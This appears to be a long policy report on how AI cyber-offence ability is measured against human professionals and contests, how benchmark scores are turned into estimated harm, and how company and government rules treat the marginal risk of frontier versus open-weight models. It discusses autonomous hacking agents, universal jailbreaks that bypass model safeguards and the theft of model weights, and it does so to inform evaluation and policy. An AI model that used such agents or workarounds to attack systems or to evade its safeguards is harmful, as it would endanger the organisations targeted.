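Comparing two models shows which is better, but not whether either could do a professional's job, so evaluators also compare models with people. They can label tasks by the skill they require, time experts on the tasks, or give people and agents the same targets. In these comparisons the model usually works alone, whereas RAND's trial measured what people achieve with a model's help.

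None of these methods measures uplift by itself. If a frontier agent outperforms nine professionals out of ten and an open-weight agent outperforms eight, an attacker who already has the open-weight agent may gain little from the frontier one. A comparison with people can therefore help measure marginal uplift only if it includes an open-weight agent, and few do.

### Skill labels

AISI labels tasks by skill level, in four tiers from technical non-expert to expert. These labels take little effort to assign, because nobody has to time a person on each task, and are easy for non-specialists to understand. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's April 2026 results on expert-level tasks, in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent and a second developer's model, evidently GPT-5.5, scored 71.4 per cent.

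The "expert" label describes how hard a task is for people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that they find hard. The tiers are also coarse, since a two-hour job and a two-week job can both require an expert. For both reasons, the results don't show that these models could do about 70 per cent of an expert's work.

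### Expert times and time horizons

Timing experts gives a finer scale. METR developed the best-known version for software engineering. The evaluator assigns each task the time a human expert would need, runs the model on all the tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A simple curve of this kind is

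p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the expert's time, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. With a horizon of three hours and b = 1, the model solves 80 per cent of 45-minute tasks, half of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 12-hour tasks. So a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do everything an expert does in three hours, or that it takes three hours itself.

In spring 2026, Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published a study that applied the method to 291 hacking tasks. Lyptus used results from ten security professionals to calibrate its estimates of how long the tasks take an expert. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main finding that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached horizons of just over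 three hours.

Those horizons are based on a budget of two million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that with ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress at the usual rate of one doubling every 5.7 months. The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one, because Lyptus reportedly reran only the tasks that the model had failed, which gave it a second attempt at them, and because few if any of the tasks would take an expert 10.5 hours.

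Lyptus also tested an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, and put it 5.7 months behind the closed models. This equals the doubling time, so on the trend the closed models could handle tasks twice as long. On the curve above, if the closed model's horizon is three hours and the open model's is one and a half, the closed model solves 50 per cent of three-hour tasks and the open one 33 per cent, a difference of 17 percentage points. The advantage is smaller on short tasks, falling to 8 points on 20-minute ones (90 per cent against 82). The exact figures depend on the assumed slope, and the real gap was probably somewhat larger, because GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were both above the trend.

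### Whose time counts

Many of the expert times are estimates. Lyptus's study grew out of a smaller one, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which found a horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. An increase from six minutes to three hours is about five doublings, which would take more than two years at Lyptus's rate, yet the two studies were less than a year apart. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes in method. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters listed the weaknesses of the first version: each model had a single attempt, AI had helped to estimate most of the human times, and all the long tasks came from CTFs.

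The human times may also have been too short. Cybench, for example, records how long the first team in a contest took to solve each puzzle. The fastest of many teams is much quicker than a typical expert, so a puzzle that would take most professionals a day may count as a two-hour task. Peters used the Cybench times as the main reference for estimating others, and agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

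AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at 80 per cent reliability, which are shorter than those at 50 per cent (a quarter as long on the curve above). Claude Sonnet 4.5's, for example, was 16 minutes. In February AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. An error that made every task look twice as long would also double every horizon without changing how fast they grow.

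By May 2026 AISI's tasks were almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. METR had the same problem with software tasks, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

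When a model solves all the long tasks, an evaluator can give only a minimum for its time horizon, and therefore only a minimum for its lead over an open-weight model. A more precise estimate would require writing longer tasks and paying experts to attempt them.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Testing people and agents on the same network avoids having to estimate how long the work would take people. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested both on the computer science networks of a large university, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to find and report vulnerabilities. The professionals had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work.

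The researchers ran several existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, against the human professionals. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other agents, up to eight at a time in this study, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

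Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. Severity points ranged from 8 for a critical vulnerability to 1 for an informational one. The table shows the best professional and four of the agents. Ranks are out of 15 (ten people and the five agents that found anything).

| Participant | Rank | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | about $60 (US average) |
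| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | not reported |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | not reported |

The paper's abstract mentions both the second place and the $18 an hour, but they belong to different versions of the system. The version that came second cost almost as much as an average American penetration tester, someone organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The $18 version did better than five of the ten professionals, which is still remarkable for the price. Neither price includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout, the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network, or the work of rejecting false reports. Almost half of the cheaper version's reports were invalid or duplicates, whereas eight of the ten professionals had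 no reports rejected and the other two had one each.

ARTEMIS's second place is also uncertain, because the third-placed participant was only 5.2 points behind and a single extra finding could have reversed the order. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one counted run, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. They report in an appendix that they studied how the third-placed participant had worked and used that analysis to design a second version of the scaffold. If that was the version that came second, it had indirectly benefited from a person's experience of the same network.

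The scaffold made a large difference on the live network, where GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent. On Cybench's puzzles, it scored 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. An evaluator who chose a scaffold using puzzles alone could therefore badly underestimate what a model, open or closed, can do in a real network.

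ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical one that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled poorly. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its pages. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It seems to have had more trouble knowing where to look than carrying out the attacks, and a human partner might provide that guidance.

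Conditions were easier than in a real intrusion, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. But the test was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and this made it harder. A longer test might have favoured the professionals, who were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a weakness after finding it.

### Open contests between people and AI

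Contests offer far more human participants, but less control over who they are and how hard they try. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two contests that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, helped run with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025. In the first, four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, which put it in the top 5 per cent of the 403 registered teams, but only the top 13 per cent of the 158 teams that solved at least one puzzle.

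The organisers had chosen puzzles that agents could solve without contacting other machines, and set the difficulty so that an earlier agent would solve about half. The second contest had 62 challenges, which were more varied. CAI solved 20 of them and came 859th of 8,129 teams. Palisade's own agents solved between two and five, mainly because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines, which the agents' scaffolds couldn't do.

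Speed decided many of the places in the first contest, since teams that solved the same number of puzzles were ranked by time. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI finished 30 minutes before the next AI team with an equal score. A lead of that size would rarely matter to a criminal who has weeks. The best human teams kept pace with the agents, and told the organisers that they had learned the standard techniques through long experience of such contests.

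Petrov and Volkov used the second contest to estimate a time horizon of about one hour, ten times what Peters found a few months later. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and they also measured human time differently. Hack The Box counts the time between a median participant first opening a challenge and submitting the flag, which may include meals, sleep and work on other puzzles.

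Hack The Box held a larger contest, NeuroGrid, in November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human teams on 36 challenges. It reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, though, the rate was 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human teams, a ratio of 1.7, and the ratio was about the same among the top 5 per cent of teams. Much of the 3.2-fold advantage therefore seems to come from human teams that barely took part. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

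These AI teams were not fully autonomous. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth with Claude Code and Codex. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but restarted the agents when they gave up and encouraged them to try new approaches. Such a team is closer to an attacker with an AI assistant than to an unaided model, and its score depends partly on the supervisor's persistence.

### Human teams that use AI

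Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had registered an AI agent. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025, but the challenges and participants had also changed, so the increase doesn't show how much AI contributed. Using these teams as the human baseline would understate AI's advantage, because many of them had AI agents too.

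Organisers can avoid this by banning AI and holding the contest in person, as EPFL (2026) did for the final of its LakeCTF. Alternatively, they can measure participants' skill with AI and include it in the comparison. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did so at a live event, and found that people with little CTF experience but a lot of AI experience scored competitively. People with moderate CTF experience who were new to AI solved few challenges, so a ranking by security skill alone would not have predicted the results.

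Most contests also have no opponent who reacts. An exception is the 2026 final of the US collegiate cyber defence competition, in which teams protect networks from human attackers. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents came seventh of 11, against teams of eight students. Because the result concerns defence, it is limited evidence of how well the same agents would attack, but it suggests that high scores on undefended puzzles may not carry over to a live contest.

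### Where open-weight agents took part

Lyptus's study and AISI's tests on The Last Ones each included an open-weight model. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3 once completed an attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Every model in the ARTEMIS study was closed. The published accounts of the Palisade contests don't identify an open-weight agent, and Hack The Box doesn't break down its NeuroGrid results by model. These comparisons therefore show how capable AI had become relative to people, but not how much a frontier model adds for an attacker who can download an open-weight one.

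The ARTEMIS study would be the easiest to extend, because Lin and colleagues have published the scaffold and plan to build replicas of environments like the one they used for repeated tests. An evaluator could run an open-weight model and a frontier model on a replica, several times each and with equal budgets, and compare both with the ten professionals' results. The most useful figure would be the number of serious vulnerabilities that the frontier agent found and the open-weight agent missed, since two agents with similar ranks may have found different vulnerabilities.

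## From test scores to estimated harm

A frontier agent may find ten serious vulnerabilities that an open-weight agent missed, but this matters only if it leads to more or worse attacks. For that to happen, attackers have to adopt the agent, it has to help with a step that was holding them back, and their targets have to stay exposed for long enough. Test scores don't measure any of these conditions, so risk modellers have tried to estimate the harm separately. Their estimates are very uncertain and start from a baseline without AI.

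### Phishing after ChatGPT

Risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a benchmark covers only the first step and part of the second. A high score makes it more likely that attackers will use a model, but it doesn't show how many will do so or how much damage they will cause.

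Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Studies had found that language models write such emails well, and from November 2022 anyone could use ChatGPT. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. This suggests that the supply of cheap web addresses limited phishing more than the quality of the emails did.

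The figures are also consistent with slow adoption, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes very convincing emails would be of little use to them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. Open-weight agents don't meet all of these conditions equally well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading US models, but the equipment and skill needed to run a large model privately may put off beginners.

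The evidence behind this argument is old. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested chatbots of the time on 100 realistic technical questions. The models were usually willing to answer but only moderately accurate, so the researchers judged the risk from such assistance to be moderate. An agent that builds working exploits by itself offers attackers much more than those chatbots did, but its effect on the number of intrusions depends on how often a lack of exploits had stopped attackers.

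### A five-step attack

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an example with invented figures. Suppose that an attack has five steps and fails if any of them fails. An attacker without AI who reaches each step has a 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 chance of completing it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.036, or 3.6 per cent.

A model that raises the chance of success at the third step from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the overall chance to 10.8 per cent. A model that makes the first step certain to succeed raises the overall chance only to 4 per cent, although it would score 100 per cent on a test of that step and the other model would score 60 per cent on a test of the third. Improving a step that succeeds with probability p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, which is five for the third step and about 1.1 for the first. A benchmark score is therefore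 most informative when its tasks resemble the steps at which attackers usually fail, and RAND has advised evaluators to measure these bottlenecks.

Finding the bottlenecks requires data on real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. The study defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources, and estimated how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. Such reductions can matter even when the chance of success stays the same, because an attacker who completes a step in a day rather than a month can attempt more attacks.

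To estimate harm from the chance of success, suppose that 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year and that every success costs the victim $50,000. A success rate of 3.6 per cent would mean 36 successes and $1.8 million in losses a year, while 10.8 per cent would mean 108 successes and $5.4 million. If the model also attracts 50 new attackers who do equally well, losses rise to $8.1 million, an increase that no test of the model's hacking skill would reveal.

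Defenders can reduce these numbers. If they make the third step harder, so that attackers with the model succeed at it 30 per cent of the time instead of 60, the whole attack succeeds 5.4 per cent of the time, half as often as before but still more often than without AI.

It is unclear how quickly defenders can do this. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fixing a vulnerability protects against every attacker who would have used it, whichever model they run. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence against OpenAI's models, and its head, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

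### Six steps from score to harm

Two papers from December 2025, written largely by researchers at SaferAI, turn this kind of calculation into a six-step method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cyber attacks.

The modellers first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. To see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets, the modellers included separate scenarios for ransomware against small and large companies, and for sabotage of small and large infrastructure. They left out attacks for which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the nine results can't show how much AI helps attackers on average.

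The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. As in the invented attack, the chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step in the attack. These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network and moving through it. The calculation treats each step as either succeeding or failing, with no alternative route for the attacker. Real attackers can recover from partial failures, but including every route would require far more estimates.

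Third, the modellers estimate each factor for the baseline without AI. The data are patchy because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

Fourth, they select indicators of what an AI model can do. They considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. The modellers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and represent a model's capability by the hardest task it can solve. This is only approximate, since a model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

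The fifth step, which links benchmark results to attacks, relies on judgement. For ransomware against small companies, the modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of a series of increasingly difficult benchmark tasks, the experts estimated how an AI able to solve it would change a factor such as the chance of getting into a company's network. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a full set came to 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They then discussed and revised their answers.

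Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too much expert time, so the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates for the other eight. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts to get more varied answers, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a simulation combines the estimates. Each round picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Many rounds produce a distribution of possible losses. The values in a round all come from the same expert because someone who expects AI to attract many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Mixing experts within a round would tend to average out such differences and make the total look more certain than it is.

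### What the models estimated

The modellers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench and OpenAI's o3, running in the Codex agent, scored 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The hypothetical AI raised them much further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change, partly because, in Claude's estimates, more attempts increased the risk of being caught.

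The largest increase Claude estimated from the AI of October 2025 was in phishing by amateurs, where Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found no sign of an effect in the 2023 figures. AI had improved since then, and Claude's explanation included AI's ability to research individual victims as well as write better emails. But Claude had no benchmark of deception to base this estimate on, so the estimate needs checking against newer crime figures before anyone relies on it.

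In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell below the baseline. Claude's explanation was that the AI tools of the time could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The modellers also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the mean μ from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

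Suppose the baseline damage has a most likely value of 2, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 21, which gives a mean of 5. If Claude keeps the most likely value at 2 but gives a range of only 1 to 3, the mean falls to 2. AI then appears to have reduced the damage by 60 per cent, although the most likely value has not changed. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, so at least part of the apparent benefit to victims is an artefact of those ranges.

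The ransomware scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated shows how uncertain the totals are. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. If the same bias affects the eight scenarios that only Claude estimated, those results could be far too low.

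The human experts are not a reliable standard either. One gave a figure a third of the baseline for no apparent reason, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts' combined distribution was so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses. An official who used the mean would plan for a level of loss that the experts together thought fairly unlikely, while using the median would largely ignore the worst cases.

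The modellers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but publishing numbers lets other people check them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and national statistics show no change, researchers can look for the faulty assumption, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is very hard to disprove. The check would be imperfect because the models leave out new defences, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. A prediction could therefore fail because defenders did better than expected.

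### Using an open-weight agent as the baseline

The method's baseline assumes that attackers have no AI that can solve even the easiest benchmark task the modellers used. To find what a frontier model adds in late 2026, an evaluator would have to estimate losses once with the best open-weight agent and once with the frontier model, then compare the two. In the invented attack, suppose the open-weight agent raises the third step to 0.5 and the frontier model raises it to 0.6, while everything else stays the same.

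| Attacker's tool | Chance at the third step | Chance for the whole attack | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 3.6% | $1.8 million |
| Open-weight agent | 0.5 | 9.0% | $4.5 million |
| Frontier model | 0.6 | 10.8% | $5.4 million |

The frontier model triples losses compared with no AI, but increases them by only a fifth, or $0.9 million, compared with the open-weight agent.

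The open-weight agent also changes the bottleneck, because it makes the third step no harder than the second or fourth. A frontier model that raised the chance of success at the second step from 0.5 to 0.75, with no further improvement at the third, would bring the overall chance to 13.5 per cent, a larger gain than the one in the table. An evaluator who identified the third step as the bottleneck from attacks without AI might keep testing it and overlook the second.

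Past losses are less useful for estimating this baseline, since most occurred before capable open-weight agents existed. More recent losses come from attacks with open models, closed models or no AI, and investigators often can't tell which. Experts would therefore have to estimate losses both with open-weight agents and with the frontier model. Some of their errors would cancel out in the ratio between the two. If they overestimate the number of attackers tenfold in both cases, both losses are ten times too high, but the frontier model still adds a fifth. The estimated difference in dollars would also be ten times too high, so the ratio is the safer figure here.

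The indicators would also need replacing. Cybench is already saturated. If a frontier model and an open-weight agent can both solve a benchmark's hardest task, the method assigns them the same capability and would estimate that the frontier model adds no risk, even if it is far better at work the benchmark doesn't test. ExploitGym would be more useful, at least for scenarios that depend on new exploits, because it still separates open-weight models from the best closed ones.

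### Safeguards and the riskiest model

The calculations so far assume that attackers can use everything a model is capable of. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes the same assumption, because attackers could still get past the safeguards of frontier models in 2025. It suggests that later versions could multiply their estimates by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

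This probability could differ greatly between open and closed models. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

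In the invented figures, the open-weight agent raises attackers' chance of success by 5.4 percentage points compared with no AI, and the frontier model raises it by 7.2 points if attackers have unrestricted access. If the frontier model's safeguards work perfectly against some attackers and not at all against others, the weaker open-weight agent adds more risk as long as fewer than three-quarters of attackers get past them (5.4 / 7.2 = 0.75).

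SaferAI's results don't show how well Opus 4.7's safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker. Refusing a benchmark task is easier than withstanding weeks of attempts to get round the refusal. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which bypass safeguards across many kinds of request, in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can block a jailbreak once they know about it, but an attacker who keeps it secret may be able to use it for some time.

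GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious requests, so its safeguards might hinder a beginner who uses the model without modifying it.

Attackers can also steal access. A stolen customer account normally still has the model's safeguards, but an approved defender's account may have fewer. Stolen weights would be worse, since the thief could use the model as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The most capable model could then be the most dangerous, even if its public version refuses harmful requests. The attackers best able to steal weights are also likely to be among the most skilled, so averaging the probability of access across attackers could understate the potential damage.

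When safeguards do work, blocked attackers can turn to an open-weight agent. Suppose one attacker in ten gets unrestricted access to the frontier model. If the other nine have no AI, attacks succeed 4.3 per cent of the time on average (0.1 × 10.8 + 0.9 × 3.6), which is 60 per cent less often than if everyone had access. If the nine use the open-weight agent instead, the average is 9.2 per cent, only 15 per cent lower than if everyone had access. The safeguards still prevent nine-tenths of what the frontier model would have added to the open-weight baseline, but they can't reduce that baseline.

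### Which models attackers use

Records of real attacks could replace some of these assumptions, but they come largely from developers of closed models, who can observe their own customers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite reports by OpenAI and Google from 2024 and early 2025. The attackers in these reports mostly used ordinary chatbots for simple jobs, such as debugging malicious code or looking up vulnerabilities, and did not try to build autonomous agents. In late 2025, however, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that was largely autonomous.

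The government evidence that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite does not show which models attackers preferred. The FBI counted complaints, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2024 that using AI in cyber operations still required moderate expertise. Booz Allen's account of AI-run attacks in 2026 does not link any of them to an open-weight model.

Closed models can account for most publicly known cases even if more attackers use open-weight ones, so these cases don't show that attackers prefer closed models. Suppose that 100 attackers use closed models, 300 use open-weight ones, and each carries out one attack. If developers catch 20 per cent of the first group and investigators identify the model in 1 per cent of the second group's attacks, the public record will contain 20 cases with closed models and three with open-weight ones.

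The reports are better evidence that some attackers use closed models despite the safeguards and monitoring. They may do so because closed models are more capable or easier to use, or because they already have an account. Those reasons may be weaker now, because the open-weight models available at the time of the reports, in 2024 and 2025, were much less capable than GLM-5.3. Incident reports would be more useful for estimating which models attackers choose if they also gave the number of AI-assisted attacks in which investigators could not identify the model.

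## Marginal risk in company and government rules

Safeguards on one model can't stop attackers from using another, so several AI companies have said in their safety frameworks that they may relax their safeguards if a comparable model with weaker ones is already available. These frameworks set out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and how it will control them. Williams and colleagues examined these provisions in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by then, at least six took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

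### The provisions in October 2025

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions for adjusting safeguards in response to another developer's release. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two danger levels, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes in full. "High" capabilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" ones create a new kind of risk. If another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own after rigorously confirming that this had happened. It would also have to conclude that overall risk would not rise "meaningfully" and announce the change. Its safeguards would have to stay stricter than the other developer's, and it would have to share information to support the claim that they were.

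Under the clause, a rival's release would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not abandon them, although fairly weak ones might be enough if the rival had almost none. Fortune (2025) made the clause sound broader than it is, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

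Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

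In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a broad provision that had made its adoption of safety protocols depend partly on whether other companies adopted them. It kept a narrower provision about security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. This provision lets the company apply less security to a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version, which allowed comparison only with models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The later wording lacks that condition, so the company could apparently compare its model with one that had already helped attackers.

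Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take other models into account earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. For Meta, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this wording means that neither of two equally capable models would reach the threshold, because attackers could use the other one. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models. Amazon's test for offensive cyber operations compares a model with publicly available research and tools.

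A comparison at this stage is less visible than OpenAI's exception, because the model never reaches the level that would require stronger safeguards and so the company has nothing to announce.

Some companies use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide which safeguards it needs. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High threshold compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. A model could therefore count as dangerous because it adds a great deal to the tools of 2021, yet get weaker safeguards because it adds little beyond what a competitor's model already offers.

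### What has changed since

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework. The existing version remained in use after that. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress. The 2025 clause on competitors therefore appears to stand, though the rewrite could change it.

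Even under that clause, GLM-5.3 would probably not justify weaker safeguards for Astra, which completed a much larger share of the attack scenarios in a similar test. The exception applies only if an open-weight model is comparable to the closed one, and the best closed models are usually ahead.

Anthropic has changed its policy most. It replaced the old exception in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it won't promise to act alone on all of its recommendations for the industry.

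Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high, and partly justifies going ahead by its own small contribution, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how much that comparison influenced the decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

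The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

These rules may matter little for cyber offence. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite removed references to cyber operations, which the previous version had kept only under "active assessment". They suggest Anthropic may think such operations are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The July version has no cyber threshold either. Anthropic can still include cyber risks in a Risk Report or hold back a model because of them, as it did with Mythos Preview in April, but the policy doesn't set a level of hacking ability that would require it to do either.

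The position of the other four companies is less certain. Google DeepMind's announcement of its September 2025 framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) has an update dated 17 April 2026, so the wording on security may have changed. The Meta, Microsoft and Amazon provisions date from February 2025. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still quoted Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, but companies revise these documents often.

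### European, American and British rules

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. It distinguishes security measures from safety measures, such as restrictions on what a model will do. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to let a company compare its model with open-weight ones when deciding on security measures. It is less clear whether the company may do so for safety measures.

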